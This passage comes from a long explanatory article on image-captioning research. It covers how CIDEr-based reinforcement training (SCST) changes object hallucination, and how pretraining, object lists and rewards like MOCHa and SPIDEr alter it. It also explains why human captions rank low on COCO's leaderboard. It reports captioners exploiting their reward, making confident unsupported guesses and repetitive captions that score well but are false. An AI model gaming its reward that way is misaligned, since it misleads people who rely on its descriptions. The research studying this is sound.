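Chance could explain some of the smaller changes. If the two versions of a captioner had described separate random sets of 5,000 images, the difference between their CHAIRs values would have a standard error of about 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points. The rises for TopDown and TopDown-BB are much larger than that. FC's fall of 1.0 point and Att2In's rise of 1.4 are both less certain. The results also don't show how much retraining a captioner from a different random start would change its score.

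Att2In's result also depends on how it chooses its words. All the captions in the table come from beam search with a beam of five, which keeps the five most probable partial captions at every step. A beam of five gave less hallucination than a smaller beam for every captioner with ordinary training, but not for every captioner trained with SCST. After SCST, Att2In's CHAIRs was 12.2% with a beam of five but 10.8% with a beam of one (greedy decoding).

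That 10.8% equals Att2In's rate before SCST with a beam of five. With a beam of one, the rate before SCST must have been higher, since ordinarily trained captioners hallucinated more with smaller beams. So CIDEr training seems to have slightly lowered Att2In's CHAIRs with greedy decoding, the setting for which SCST trains. Rohrbach and colleagues don't give the other captioners' scores with a beam of one, so we can't make the same comparison for TopDown.

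Biten and colleagues provide a partial check, using later captioners without beam search. They trained UpDown (another name for TopDown-BB) and AoA, a newer design with a second attention step. They also trained versions that receive a list of the objects in the image as an extra input. The list came from COCO's labels during training and from an object detector during testing.

| Captioner | CIDEr | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
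|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 108.4 → 121.5 | 10.1% → 11.9% | 6.9% → 7.7% |
| AoA | 111.0 → 127.2 | 9.1% → 9.6% | 6.2% → 6.1% |
| UpDown with object list | 112.7 → 124.7 | 6.4% → 5.9% | 4.1% → 3.7% |
| AoA with object list | 110.0 → 119.6 | 7.1% → 7.8% | 4.4% → 4.8% |

The rise in UpDown's hallucination rate confirms the 2018 result without beam search. AoA gained 16 CIDEr points with almost no change in hallucination, and UpDown with the object list improved on every measure. Biten and colleagues nevertheless conclude that self-critical training makes captioners hallucinate more, and they cite FC's 2018 results as part of their evidence, although FC's hallucination rate fell. Across the ten captioners they trained themselves, including variants with altered training captions, CHAIRs rose in six and fell in four. Those four were all versions of UpDown with the object list.

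CIDEr training can therefore increase hallucination considerably, as it did most clearly in TopDown, but the effect depends on the captioner. CIDEr rose in all of these comparisons, whether CHAIR rose or fell.

### When a guess pays

Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr may not penalize invented objects enough, so that training raises the score and the hallucination rate together. They offer this only as a hypothesis. None of these papers works out how weak the penalty would have to be, but the condition is simple. Suppose a captioner isn't sure whether to name an object. Let p be the chance that the object matches the references, G the amount by which a match would raise the score, and C the amount by which a miss would lower it. Naming the object raises the expected score if

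p × G > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (G + C)

In the example of the girl, suppose the captioner has written "a girl reading a book on a couch" and has detected a pet, but not which kind. With the invented word weights used earlier, adding the right pet raises the CIDEr score by 0.073 and adding the wrong one lowers it by 0.080. Naming a pet therefore raises the expected score if the probability of being right is above 0.080 ÷ (0.073 + 0.080), or 52%. A captioner that correctly assigns a 60% probability to a dog would score higher on average by naming it, and would be wrong in four captions out of ten.

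The threshold is lower for something that every writer mentions. Adding "on a couch" to "a girl reading a book" raises the score by 0.18. If there were no couch and none of the three writers had mentioned one, adding it would lower the score by 0.09. The captioner would gain on average from naming a couch whenever its chance of being right was above about one in three.

Suppose that in 40% of the pictures that look like this one to the captioner, every writer mentions a couch, and in the other 60% no writer does. Ordinary training teaches the captioner to give the couch a probability of about 40%, so if it always chooses the most probable continuation, it will stop after "book". Because 40% is above the threshold, CIDEr training would teach it to add the couch every time, and most of those mentions would be false.

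A common object is a good guess mainly because it is more likely to be in the image. CIDEr also gives common words a low weight, but this reduces the gain from a correct guess as well as the loss from a wrong one. If "dog" and "cat" had half the weight in the example, both G and C would fall by more than two-thirds, and the threshold would still be 52%.

Someone who relies on the caption may want a much higher confidence threshold for naming objects than the one CIDEr sets in the simplified example. If naming an absent object does nine times as much harm as naming a present one does good, a captioner should name an object only when its confidence is at least 90%.

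If each caption with an invented object contains only one, the published rates imply that TopDown named roughly 138 objects per hundred captions before SCST and 155 afterwards. About five of the 17 extra objects were invented, so about 70% of the extra objects were correct, compared with 94% of those it named before SCST. A captioner that had learned to make less certain guesses would be expected to show this pattern, but rounding in the published rates makes the estimate imprecise, and SCST may also have changed many other words.

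The threshold may also help explain the exceptions. A captioner that makes many poor guesses after ordinary training would score higher by dropping those below the threshold, which would lower its hallucination rate. FC and LRCN had the highest starting rates. However, the starting rate can't be the whole explanation, because AoA with the object list started low and got worse, while UpDown with the list started even lower and got better.

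SCST also makes captioners more confident. In Rennie and colleagues' boat example, the typical probability of a word in the top caption rose from about 0.29 to 0.82 for the captioners with attention. It rose from about 0.37 to 0.69 for those without attention, although their new caption was wrong. Ordinary training teaches captioners to match the variety of human captions, while reinforcement learning teaches them to find wording that scores well and use it every time.

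### What captioners guess

A captioner can easily draw its guesses from the language prior. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the words "sitting" and "top" often came before an invented dining table, since people sit at tables and objects sit on top of them. "Kitchen" often came before an invented sink, and "laying" before an invented bed. The contents of the picture had a similar effect. Captioners tended to add a laptop when a cat was present and a chair when a dog was present.

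Furniture made up between 20% and 50% of invented objects, depending on the captioner. Invented objects also tended to come late in the sentence, on average at the sixth word of nine, when the captioner can guess the next word from several earlier ones. Biten and colleagues found that, for a photograph of a man on a beach, UpDown added a surfboard to its caption and AoA added a frisbee. The beach actually had a clock on it, which AoA named only after Biten and colleagues retrained it on captions with altered combinations of objects.

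Rohrbach and colleagues used the image network and the language network from the broccoli example to measure whether errors came from the image or from the language prior. An object's image consistency is the probability that the image network gives it. A word's language consistency is 1 if the language network ranks it first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. The language network ranked the invented "fork" first, so it scored 1.

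They then removed parts of TopDown one at a time until it had the same design as FC, and measured every version on the Karpathy test images.

| Version | CIDEr | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|
| Full TopDown | 103.4 | 10.8% |
| Without attention | 99.7 | 14.2% |
| Also without a map of where features are in the image | 81.3 | 25.7% |
| Also with one generator layer where there were two | 80.2 | 25.7% |
| Also with the image as input only at the start (FC) | 85.1 | 23.6% |

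The versions that invented fewer objects made errors more consistent with the image network, such as mistaking one animal for another, while those that invented more made errors more consistent with the language network. Most of the increase in invented objects came from removing the map of features, which left the generator without information about where things were in the image. When the generator gets less information from the image, it seems to rely more on the word patterns it has learned.

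In the "Robust split", a harder division of COCO, the pairs of objects in the test captions don't appear together in the training captions. TopDown's CHAIRs rose from 8.4% to 11.3% on these images. Image consistency fell for all the versions, while language consistency was about the same for each. Early in FC's training, its errors resembled the language network's, and later they resembled the image network's, so FC apparently learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture.

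This analysis supports the idea that captioners predict words from language patterns when they recognise an image's contents poorly. It doesn't establish that CIDEr training makes them do so more often, because the versions differed in network design, not in reward. Testing that would still require comparing the language consistency of a single captioner's errors before and after SCST.

### Rewards other than CIDEr

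The 2018 comparison also included a captioner with a different training signal. In *Speaking the Same Language*, Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues (2017) trained it against a second network, a discriminator, which takes an image and a set of captions and predicts whether people or the captioner wrote them. The captioner is trained to write captions that the discriminator classifies as human. Its CIDEr score was 100.4 with ordinary training and 79.3 with adversarial training, a drop that would have put it much lower on a CIDEr leaderboard. But adversarial training also reduced its CHAIRs from 10.7% to 8.2% and its CHAIRi from 7.7% to 6.5%.

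Shetty and colleagues also had people check the captions, and these judges found the adversarial captioner's about as correct as the ordinary version's. Much of the fall in CIDEr probably comes from wording. The adversarial captioner produces more varied sentences, and Shetty and colleagues point out that n-gram metrics give higher scores to captions made of frequent phrases. "A cross country skier makes his way through the snow" may describe a picture well and still share few phrases with five human captions.

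Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that hallucination fell because the discriminator could treat an invented object as a sign that a machine wrote the caption. This is plausible because the discriminator was also trained to reject human captions taken from other images. Those captions were fluent, so it could reject them only by comparing them with the image. But adversarial training changed the captions in several ways at once. By the same rough estimate as before, the captioner also named about 9% fewer COCO objects, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake. CHAIRi fell as well, so naming fewer objects can't account for the whole improvement.

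A more direct test of the weak-penalty hypothesis would keep CIDEr and increase the penalty for false content. Pasunuru and Bansal (2017) did something close to this for captions of short videos in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*. They noticed that captions sampled during CIDEr training could earn high rewards despite an absurd error. "A man and a whale are swimming in a pool" scored 192.5 because it closely matched a reference caption about a man and a woman swimming in the pool. By comparison, their ordinarily trained captioners averaged 44.6 on one collection of videos and 83.9 on another.

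Pasunuru and Bansal addressed this with a network that estimates the probability that one sentence follows logically from another. It gave the whale caption a probability of 0.02. If no reference supported a caption with a probability of at least 0.33, they subtracted a fixed penalty, roughly equal to an ordinary captioner's average score, from its CIDEr reward. If that average were 0.7 in the example of the girl, subtracting it for the wrong pet would raise the threshold for guessing from 52% to 91%.

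On the first collection, the new reward produced a CIDEr score of 51.7, slightly above the 51.0 from training on CIDEr alone. Raters compared 250 pairs of captions for relevance to the video. They preferred the new captioner in 18.4% of pairs and the CIDEr-trained one in 11.6%, and saw no difference in the rest. A larger penalty improved the captions without lowering CIDEr, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the raters judged relevance in general and did not count invented objects, and the penalty also applied to wrong actions and to true statements that no reference supported.

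The same study has evidence in favour of CIDEr training. Compared with the ordinary captioner, the captioner trained on CIDEr alone won 21.6% of pairs and lost 13.6%. Training on BLEU raised BLEU scores, but people rated the resulting captions below the ordinary captioner's.

*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) reports that training with SPICE as the reward produced long, repetitive captions, although SPICE might seem safer because it compares objects and relations instead of phrases. For a photograph of a man looking through a book, the SPICE-trained captioner wrote that he was "sitting in front of a book and a laptop on a table" and then mentioned a laptop twice more. None of the five references mentions one. The ordinary captioner had already invented a laptop in the same picture, and SPICE training didn't remove the error.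 For a fire engine, the SPICE-trained captioner repeatedly mentioned a double-decker bus. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* attributes part of the problem to the fact that SPICE doesn't penalise duplicate tuples, so a caption can repeat itself without losing score.

Liu and colleagues then trained on the sum of SPICE and CIDEr, which they called SPIDEr. With this reward, the captioner correctly named both the fire truck and the book. They also asked experienced raters to judge captions for 492 images as bad, okay, good or excellent. They told the raters to call a caption bad if it missed the main content of the image or contained obviously hallucinated objects, activities or relationships. After ordinary training, raters judged 38% of the captions better than bad. Training on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE raised that share significantly,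 and training on SPIDEr raised it another four percentage points, even though the captioner trained on the mixture scored higher on all four metrics in the mixture.

This is the best evidence in these studies that training on text metrics can make captions better overall. It is compatible with the rise in TopDown's hallucination rate, because the ratings don't distinguish captions that omit the main subject from captions that invent something. A captioner that missed fewer main subjects but invented a few more minor objects, such as side tables, would probably score better on this scale.

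Researchers can also make the reward depend directly on how many objects a caption invents. CHAIR alone would favour captions that name few objects, so *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the F1 of object precision and recall, plus a penalty for drifting too far from the original captioner's word probabilities. On long COCO captions from InstructBLIP, a captioner built on a large language model, CHAIRs fell from 59.1% to 17.8%, while the share of the image's objects that the captions mentioned fell only from 71.3% to 70.2%. SPICE barely reflected the improvement, rising from 10.9 to 11.0.

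## Whether pretraining or a different reward removes the effect

Most of the captioners in these tests learned to describe pictures from COCO's captions alone. Around 2020, developers began pretraining captioners on millions of images paired with text, much of it from the web, before training them on COCO's captions. A captioner trained on many more pictures should recognise more of what is in a new one and need to guess less.

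### Pretrained captioners on familiar and unfamiliar objects

Dai and colleagues tested four families of captioners (OSCAR, VinVL, BLIP and OFA) pretrained on between 6.5 million and 129 million image-text pairs. For all but BLIP, they compared a version with ordinary training on COCO to one that also had CIDEr training (SCST). They tested VinVL Base and OFA Large on out-of-domain images from nocaps, which contain only unfamiliar objects, as well as on COCO.

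| Captioner | Test images | CIDEr | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL Base | COCO | 129.3 → 140.4 | 10.0% → 10.9% | 5.3% → 5.7% |
| VinVL Base | nocaps, out-of-domain | 83.1 → 87.5 | 21.2% → 32.1% | 12.1% → 17.4% |
| OFA Large | COCO | 140.5 → 149.5 | 8.9% → 8.1% | 4.7% → 4.2% |
| OFA Large | nocaps, out-of-domain | 103.2 → 113.1 | 10.2% → 12.4% | 6.4% → 7.1% |

On COCO, CIDEr training made little difference to hallucination. CHAIRs rose from 13.0% to 13.5% for OSCAR and from 10.5% to 10.6% for VinVL Large. By the same rough calculation as for the 2018 results, chance could explain both increases. About one caption in ten still contained an invented object, but judging by COCO alone, pretraining might seem to have removed the side effect of CIDEr training.

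On nocaps, by contrast, the share of VinVL's captions that contained an invented object rose from about a fifth to nearly a third after CIDEr training, an increase too large to be explained by chance. Its CIDEr score on the same images rose by 4.4 points, and its SPICE score rose from 10.8 to 11.7. Testing on unfamiliar images was therefore not enough to expose the problem, because CIDEr still gave the higher score to the version that hallucinated more.

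COCO's test images understate the harm because they resemble the training images. In CIDEr training, a captioner learns from COCO photographs when an uncertain guess is worth making. Suppose a small blurred object beside a keyboard is a computer mouse in four out of five COCO photographs. Naming a mouse will raise the average score in training, and the guess will be right about as often on the test images, which come from the same collection. The same guess may usually be wrong in a photograph of unfamiliar equipment, but CIDEr training never scored the captioner on photographs like that.

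A captioner could avoid these errors by becoming less confident on unfamiliar images and leaving out doubtful objects. SCST works against this because it makes captioners more confident in wording that scored well. Dai and colleagues similarly speculate that captioners add detail at a greater risk of error after CIDEr training and have less evidence to use when the objects are unfamiliar, but they don't test this.

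Their two examples are consistent with this. One photograph shows a green garbage can with an orange face on it. VinVL Base described it as "A green waste container with a face painted on it" after ordinary training and "A green waste container with a picture of a dog on it" after CIDEr training. In the other, one of the human writers described a dresser with closed drawers "and something on top". OFA Large's caption was "A dresser with a bunch of drawers on it" before CIDEr training and "A chest of drawers with a mirror on top of it" afterward. There is no mirror in the photograph, although a mirror is a sensible guess about what stands on a dresser. The original CHAIR would have missed this error because "mirror" isn't among COCO's 80 object types.

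Even when CHAIR is adapted to nocaps, its hallucination rates may be too low. On nocaps, a metric by Petryk and colleagues detected 30.8% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR did, compared with 13.6% more on a set of COCO captions.

### What OFA does to the general claim

OFA gained nine CIDEr points on COCO while its hallucination rate fell slightly, so, like FC, it is an exception to the claim that CIDEr training makes captioners hallucinate more. Dai and colleagues conclude that SCST harms faithfulness, but does less harm to a captioner with very good pretraining.

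OFA's rise on nocaps is also less certain than VinVL's. OFA's CHAIRs rate rose by 2.2 percentage points on the out-of-domain images, with a standard error of about 1.4 points if that group contains about 1,000 images. Some of the rise probably comes from naming more objects per caption, because CHAIRs grew by about a fifth and CHAIRi by only about a tenth.

A narrower claim still holds. CIDEr does little to discourage unsupported guesses, so the number of false ones depends mostly on how well the captioner recognises what is in the image. OFA seems to recognise unfamiliar objects much better than VinVL, since it named absent objects in half as many nocaps captions even before CIDEr training. But the two captioners differ in both design and training data, and the comparison can't show which difference matters.

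Dai and colleagues' controlled experiments give a better idea of what pretraining contributes. They built a captioner from an existing image encoder and text generator, varied the pretraining, and then trained every version on COCO in the usual way.

| Pretraining of the whole captioner | COCO CIDEr | COCO CHAIRs | nocaps CIDEr | nocaps CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120.7 | 11.6% | 59.8 | 33.5% |
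| Matching whole captions to images | 120.5 | 11.7% | 59.9 | 33.8% |
| Writing Visual Genome captions | 120.3 | 9.8% | 62.8 | 13.9% |
| Writing captions for three million web images | 122.3 | 10.9% | 92.1 | 14.5% |

Pretraining a captioner to write captions greatly reduced invented objects on nocaps, while pretraining it to match finished captions to images didn't. Dai and colleagues think that Visual Genome, which gives each photograph many short captions about single parts of the scene, teaches a captioner to describe the parts accurately before it learns to summarise the whole. Training on Visual Genome also led the captioner to name 0.24 fewer objects per nocaps caption. That doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the share of named objects that were invented also fell, from 24.2% to 9.0%.

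Pretraining on Visual Genome cut the nocaps hallucination rate by more than half but raised CIDEr by only three points. Pretraining on the web images gave almost the same hallucination rate and a CIDEr score 29 points higher. Much of that gap presumably comes from naming more of the unfamiliar objects and from wording closer to the references. Both are merits in a caption, but they are weak evidence of how often captions are false.

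### Breaking up familiar pairs of objects

Pretraining helps a captioner see more. Biten and colleagues instead tried to weaken the habit of guessing from objects that usually appear together, by changing the training captions. They used the versions of UpDown and AoA that also receive an object list, so that they could alter the caption and the list together. The procedure has three steps:

1. A program removes the adjectives attached to objects, so that "a small black cat" becomes "a cat". An adjective that suits a cat may not suit its replacement.
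2. It replaces one object in the caption with another. "A person is playing with a dog" might become "A fork is playing with a dog".
3. It makes the same replacement in the object list but leaves the visual features of the photograph unchanged.

During training, the captioner receives either the original caption or an altered one, with equal probability. When an altered caption about a dog includes a fork, the captioner can predict "fork" only by using the list, because neither the photograph nor what usually appears with dogs suggests one.

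Biten and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the replacement. The simplest gives all 80 object types the same chance. Another favours objects that rarely appear with the one that stays in the caption:

chance of choosing an object ∝ 1 ÷ (that object's share of all pairings with the object that stays)

Suppose a dog appears with a person 90 times, with a frisbee nine times and with a fork once. This rule would choose the fork 89% of the time, the frisbee 10% and the person 1%. Used for long enough, it would create a new bias towards putting forks beside dogs. The last method therefore updates the counts after every replacement, adding one for the new pair and subtracting one for the old, so that all pairs gradually become about equally common. It produced the lowest or joint lowest CHAIRs for both captioners and both kinds of training. The table gives its results, with CIDEr first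 and CHAIRs second in each cell.

| Captioner and training | Original design | With object list | With list and altered captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown, ordinary | 108.4 / 10.1% | 112.7 / 6.4% | 110.7 / 5.9% |
| UpDown, CIDEr | 121.5 / 11.9% | 124.7 / 5.9% | 125.2 / 5.8% |
| AoA, ordinary | 111.0 / 9.1% | 110.0 / 7.1% | 111.3 / 6.2% |
| AoA, CIDEr | 127.2 / 9.6% | 119.6 / 7.8% | 116.0 / 7.0% |

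UpDown hallucinated half as often and still scored higher on CIDEr. With ordinary training, AoA hallucinated less without losing CIDEr points, but with CIDEr training it lost 11 points. A researcher using CIDEr to choose between the versions in the last row would have rejected the two that hallucinated less.

Most of the improvement comes from the object list. The altered captions added at most 0.9 percentage points, and only 0.1 for UpDown after CIDEr training. The list covers the same 80 object types that CHAIR counts, an advantage that may not carry over to other objects.

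The altered captions did make the captioner use the list more. Biten and colleagues tested UpDown after ordinary training with the visual features withheld, so that it had only the list. Its CHAIRs was 35.8% without altered captions in training and 20.2% with them. Relying on the list helps more when the list is more accurate. When COCO's own labels replaced an object detector's output, altered captions lowered AoA's CHAIRs from 4.4% to 2.7% after ordinary training.

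The switch to perfect labels is also a clean test of CIDEr, because the captioner itself doesn't change. For UpDown with the object list and CIDEr training, correcting the list reduced CHAIRs from 5.9% to 3.5% and raised CIDEr from 124.7 to 125.9. For AoA, CHAIRs fell from 7.8% to 4.3% and CIDEr rose from 119.6 to 121.3. Cutting the share of captions with invented objects by about two-fifths therefore raised CIDEr by only one or two points, while SCST alone could add ten.

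Training on strange captions can also make a model's English worse. For one photograph, the original AoA wrote "A woman holding a cell phone in her hand." The retrained version correctly recognised a pair of scissors but wrote "A woman is a pair of scissors in a brown," a sentence in which CHAIR counts no error.

### Adding a penalty for contradictions

Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, left the captions alone and changed the reward. Their method, MOCHa, scores each sampled caption as follows:

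reward = α × (1 − 2p) + (1 − α) × BERTScore − drift penalty

Here p is a language network's estimate of the probability that the caption contradicts a reference, averaged over the references. BERTScore measures how close the caption is in meaning to the references, and is included to keep the caption informative. The drift penalty grows as the captioner's word probabilities move away from their starting values. The weight α balances the first two terms, and Ben-Kish and colleagues normally set it to 0.5.

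Pasunuru and Bansal's earlier reward for video captions penalised any detail that the references didn't support, even a true one. MOCHa penalises only contradictions, so a caption can mention a clock that every human writer left out. But its reward, like CIDEr, never uses the image, so an invented clock may go unpenalised too. For example, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" doesn't strictly contradict a reference that mentions only the woman and the phone.

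Ben-Kish and colleagues applied MOCHa to four pretrained captioners. In all four, CHAIRs fell and CIDEr stayed the same or rose, but the changes were small. For BLIP-2, CHAIRs fell from 2.6% to 2.3% with CIDEr unchanged at 144.3. The results for BLIP Large are more informative because they also tested that model with parts of the reward removed one at a time.

| BLIP Large | CIDEr | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
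|---|---|---|---|
| Before MOCHa | 138.4 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Full reward | 139.6 | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Without the contradiction term | 142.3 | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| Without BERTScore | 132.9 | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Without the drift penalty | 98.9 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

(Dai and colleagues measured a CHAIRs of 8.8% for BLIP Large, also on the Karpathy test images and with nearly the same CIDEr score. The two papers probably counted objects differently, so their rates shouldn't be compared.)

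The full reward removed invented objects from about 20 captions in 5,000, which could be chance. Removing the contradiction term had a larger effect. The captioner then learned mainly from similarity to the references, and its CIDEr score and hallucination rate both rose, as TopDown's had in 2018. This captioner had extensive pretraining and its reward was a newer text metric, so the problem isn't limited to CIDEr or older captioners.

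These rows also explain why papers can disagree about whether making captions more faithful lowers their CIDEr scores. The full reward improves on the original captioner in both CIDEr and hallucination. But the version with the highest CIDEr score also hallucinates most, and a team competing for first place on a CIDEr leaderboard would score almost three points lower if it used the full reward instead.

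Too much weight on avoiding contradictions makes captions vague. For a photograph of an old car in a field, the version without BERTScore wrote "Spectators could enjoy the old fashions of the fifties," which is hard to contradict but of little use to anyone who can't see the picture. The full reward produced "A vintage car parked on a field next to people." Captions averaged 20.4 words with α at 0, 12.8 at 0.5 and 9.7 at 1, so part of the difference in CHAIRs between versions comes from length. CHAIRi differs in the same direction, which suggests that a larger share of the objects named in the longer captions are not in the image.

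Ben-Kish and colleagues wanted to reduce hallucinations of all objects, not only COCO's 80 types, and built a benchmark called OpenCHAIR to measure them. It uses about 5,000 artificial images generated from captions that mention some 2,400 types of object. A language model decides whether each object in a captioner's output fits the original caption. MOCHa lowered BLIP Large's hallucination rate on OpenCHAIR from 19.2% to 18.3%. This drop is weak evidence because OpenCHAIR raises many false alarms. In a manual check of BLIP Large's captions, 44 of the 75 objects it marked as hallucinated were in the image.

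OpenCHAIR is still useful as a check on methods designed around CHAIR's object list. Ben-Kish and colleagues also tried TLC-A, which steers a captioner away from COCO object words when its confidence in them is low. TLC-A reduced BLIP Large's CHAIRs from 3.5% to 2.8%, a better result than MOCHa's, but left the OpenCHAIR rate at 19.2%.

### Newer captioners and rewards

Better pretraining has made CIDEr training (SCST) less necessary for a high score. Ben-Kish and colleagues compare BLIP-2 with two older captioners, CIIC and COSNet. Adding SCST raised CIIC's CIDEr score from 119.0 to 133.1, but it also raised its CHAIRs from 5.3% to 7.7%, even though CIIC was designed to remove misleading associations between objects. COSNet's CIDEr score rose from 127.4 to 141.1 and its CHAIRs from 4.7% to 6.8%. BLIP-2 reached a CIDEr score of 144.3 without SCST, with a CHAIRs of 2.6%.

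Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, still describes SCST as the usual second stage of training and proposes replacing it with a method that compares a group of sampled captions for each image. This should make training more stable, but it doesn't change what the reward favours.

A reward that uses the image can be exploited in other ways. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) reports that training on CLIPScore produced captions full of repeated words, with a CIDEr score of 1.1. The paper's own reward reduced the repetition by about three-quarters and raised CIDEr to 81.4, still far below the scores of ordinary captioners. These figures don't measure whether the captions named fewer absent objects.

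Penalising only invented objects can make a model leave out real ones. When Nguyen and colleagues trained InstructBLIP on CHAIR alone, the share of the image's objects that it mentioned dropped from 71.3% to 20.6%. Their combined reward for precision and coverage avoided this, and its CHAIRs was only 3.4 percentage points higher than with CHAIR alone. *CCCaption* (2026) also rewards both, scoring completeness and correctness separately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) checks individual claims against the image, partly to stop captioners from avoiding errors by saying too little.

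Much of this newer work concerns long descriptions, where the problem is now much larger. InstructBLIP named an object that was not in the image in 3.1% or 6.5% of its short captions of COCO images, depending on the wording of the request, and in about 60% of its detailed descriptions.

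## The COCO leaderboard that ranked people 250th

COCO's public leaderboard lets researchers compare captioners from different laboratories. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) report in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* that captions written by people ranked 250th on it, behind many machine entries. When Kasai and colleagues compared a sample of captions with the photographs, the human captions were clearly the best.

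### How the server scores an entry

Chen and colleagues built the COCO server because papers used different metrics, and even different implementations of the same metric. A team runs its captioner on the test photographs and uploads the captions. The server removes punctuation, splits the captions into words and compares them with the hidden reference captions. Each user may submit only a limited number of times, which makes it harder to tune a captioner to the hidden captions by trial and error.

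One set of references has five captions for every test image, and a second has 40 captions for each of 5,000 randomly chosen test images. Chen and colleagues collected the second set because many metrics agree better with human judgement when they have more references. The leaderboard ranks entries by CIDEr with 40 references.

Chen and colleagues also had someone write one extra caption for every test image, which the server scores as if a machine had written it. These captions are the human entry on the leaderboard. Their CIDEr-D score is 85.4 with five references and 91.0 with 40. (As before, scores are multiplied by 100.)

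The server's makers hoped to supplement the scores by having people judge the entries every year. They called such experiments essential for telling whether new captioners were improving or merely overfitting to a metric.

### What the judges decided in 2015

*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) describes a captioning competition held in the spring of 2015. Each team could submit up to five times. The organisers ranked the teams by CIDEr, but human judges chose the winner from the 15 most promising entries. The judges also saw human captions, which allowed the machines to be compared with people.

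The result depended on how often judges rated a caption as at least equal to a human caption and how often they believed a person had written it. The judges also scored correctness and detail from 1 to 5, as an experiment. According to Anderson and colleagues, the organisers collected 255,000 judgements in all, with three people answering each question. The table gives the results for people and the five best machine entries.

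| Entry | At least equal to a human caption | Believed to be human | Correctness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63.8% | 67.5% | 4.84 | 3.43 |
| Google | 27.3% | 31.7% | 4.11 | 2.74 |
| MSR | 26.8% | 32.2% | 4.14 | 2.66 |
| MSR Captivator | 25.0% | 30.1% | 4.15 | 2.57 |
| Montreal/Toronto | 26.2% | 27.2% | 3.93 | 2.83 |
| Berkeley LRCN | 24.6% | 26.8% | 3.92 | 2.79 |

Google and MSR (Microsoft Research) shared first place. Human captions did far better than both on every question, yet ranked eighth by CIDEr with five references, scoring 85.4 against the top entry's 94.3. With 40 references, they ranked sixth of 16 by CIDEr, third by METEOR, 11th by ROUGE and 13th by BLEU-4.

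Google's team had already seen this mismatch in its tests. On COCO images set aside for development, the team's earlier captioner scored 85.5 on CIDEr and people scored 85.4. But on a four-point scale, raters gave that captioner's COCO captions an average of 2.72. They gave human captions for photographs from another collection, Flickr8k, an average of 3.89.

Anderson and colleagues calculated how closely each metric's scores for the entries followed the judges' answers.

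| Metric | Correlation with "at least equal to a human caption" | With correctness | With detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.05 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
| CIDEr | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| SPICE | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The correctness column shows higher correlations than one might expect from metrics that ignore the photograph. Entries with higher CIDEr scores tended to be more correct. But CIDEr's correlation with detail is slightly negative, though with so few entries that could be chance. BLEU-4's negative correlation with detail is too strong to dismiss as chance.

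Cui, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning*, repeated part of the analysis with the 12 teams that had also submitted captions for COCO's validation images. They found correlations with the judges' answers to the first question of −0.02 for BLEU-4, 0.44 for CIDEr, 0.61 for METEOR and 0.76 for SPICE. They had to assume that the judges, who had seen only test images, would have given similar answers for the validation images.

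Both sets of correlations depend heavily on one entry, the human captions. The judges rated them far above all the machines, while CIDEr ranked them among the machines, and one outlier like this can greatly lower a correlation. Anderson and colleagues included the human captions in their calculation. Cui and colleagues probably did too, because their significance values fit 13 entries, not 12. CIDEr's 0.43 may therefore reflect how it treats human captions more than how well it orders captioners, though it also misranked some of the machines. SPICE was the only metric that ranked the human captions first, and the only one that identified the judges' five best machine entries.

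### Why a typical caption beats a person's

CIDEr's treatment of human captions follows from its formula. It takes the cosine between a caption and each reference, then averages. This is the same as comparing the caption with an average of the references:

CIDErₙ = u(c) · m

Here u(c) is the caption's vector g(c) scaled to length 1, and m is the average of the references' vectors, each scaled the same way. The score is highest when u(c) points in the same direction as m, so it favors a caption that mentions what most writers mention, in the words most of them use. A person usually adds something the others left out or phrases it differently, which moves the caption's vector away from m.

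The three invented references for the girl on the couch can show the size of the effect. Suppose a captioning model writes "a girl reading on a couch", which leaves out the book and the dog. The table gives the score of each human caption against the other two, and the score of the machine caption against the same two. The word weights are the same as before, and CIDEr again uses single words only.

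| Human caption under test | Its CIDEr score | Machine caption's score |
|---|---|---|
| "a girl reading a book on a couch" | 0.631 | 0.729 |
| "a girl sits on a couch with a dog" | 0.670 | 0.841 |
| "a young girl reading on a couch with her dog" | 0.746 | 0.753 |

The machine caption beats all three people, although each of them gives at least one correct detail that it lacks.

Extra references don't remove this advantage, because they only estimate the average more precisely. Going from five references to 40 raised the human CIDEr-D score from 85.4 to 91.0 and the human BLEU-4 score from 21.7 to 47.1. The BLEU-4 score rose because BLEU counts an n-gram found in any of the references, and 40 people use many more phrases than five. That didn't help people much on the BLEU-4 leaderboard, where the machines presumably gained in the same way.

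Captioners of the time did write typical captions. Vinyals and colleagues found that their captioner's top-ranked caption appeared word for word in the training data 80% of the time. This fell to 60% when they reduced the beam from 20 partial captions to three. Cui and colleagues found far fewer rare words in captions from three well-known captioners than in human ones. The difference was so marked that a network trained to tell the two apart learned to treat rare words as a sign of human writing, and it classified strings of random words as human. The researchers had to add such strings to its training data as examples of bad captions.

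### Beating the human score on nocaps

For a while, nocaps seemed to be an exception. Agrawal and colleagues set up its leaderboard in 2019 and focused on CIDEr and SPICE. Captioners that train on extra human captions have a separate leaderboard. The eleventh human caption for each image serves as the human entry.

| nocaps test images | People's CIDEr | Best captioner's CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 80.6 | 76.0 |
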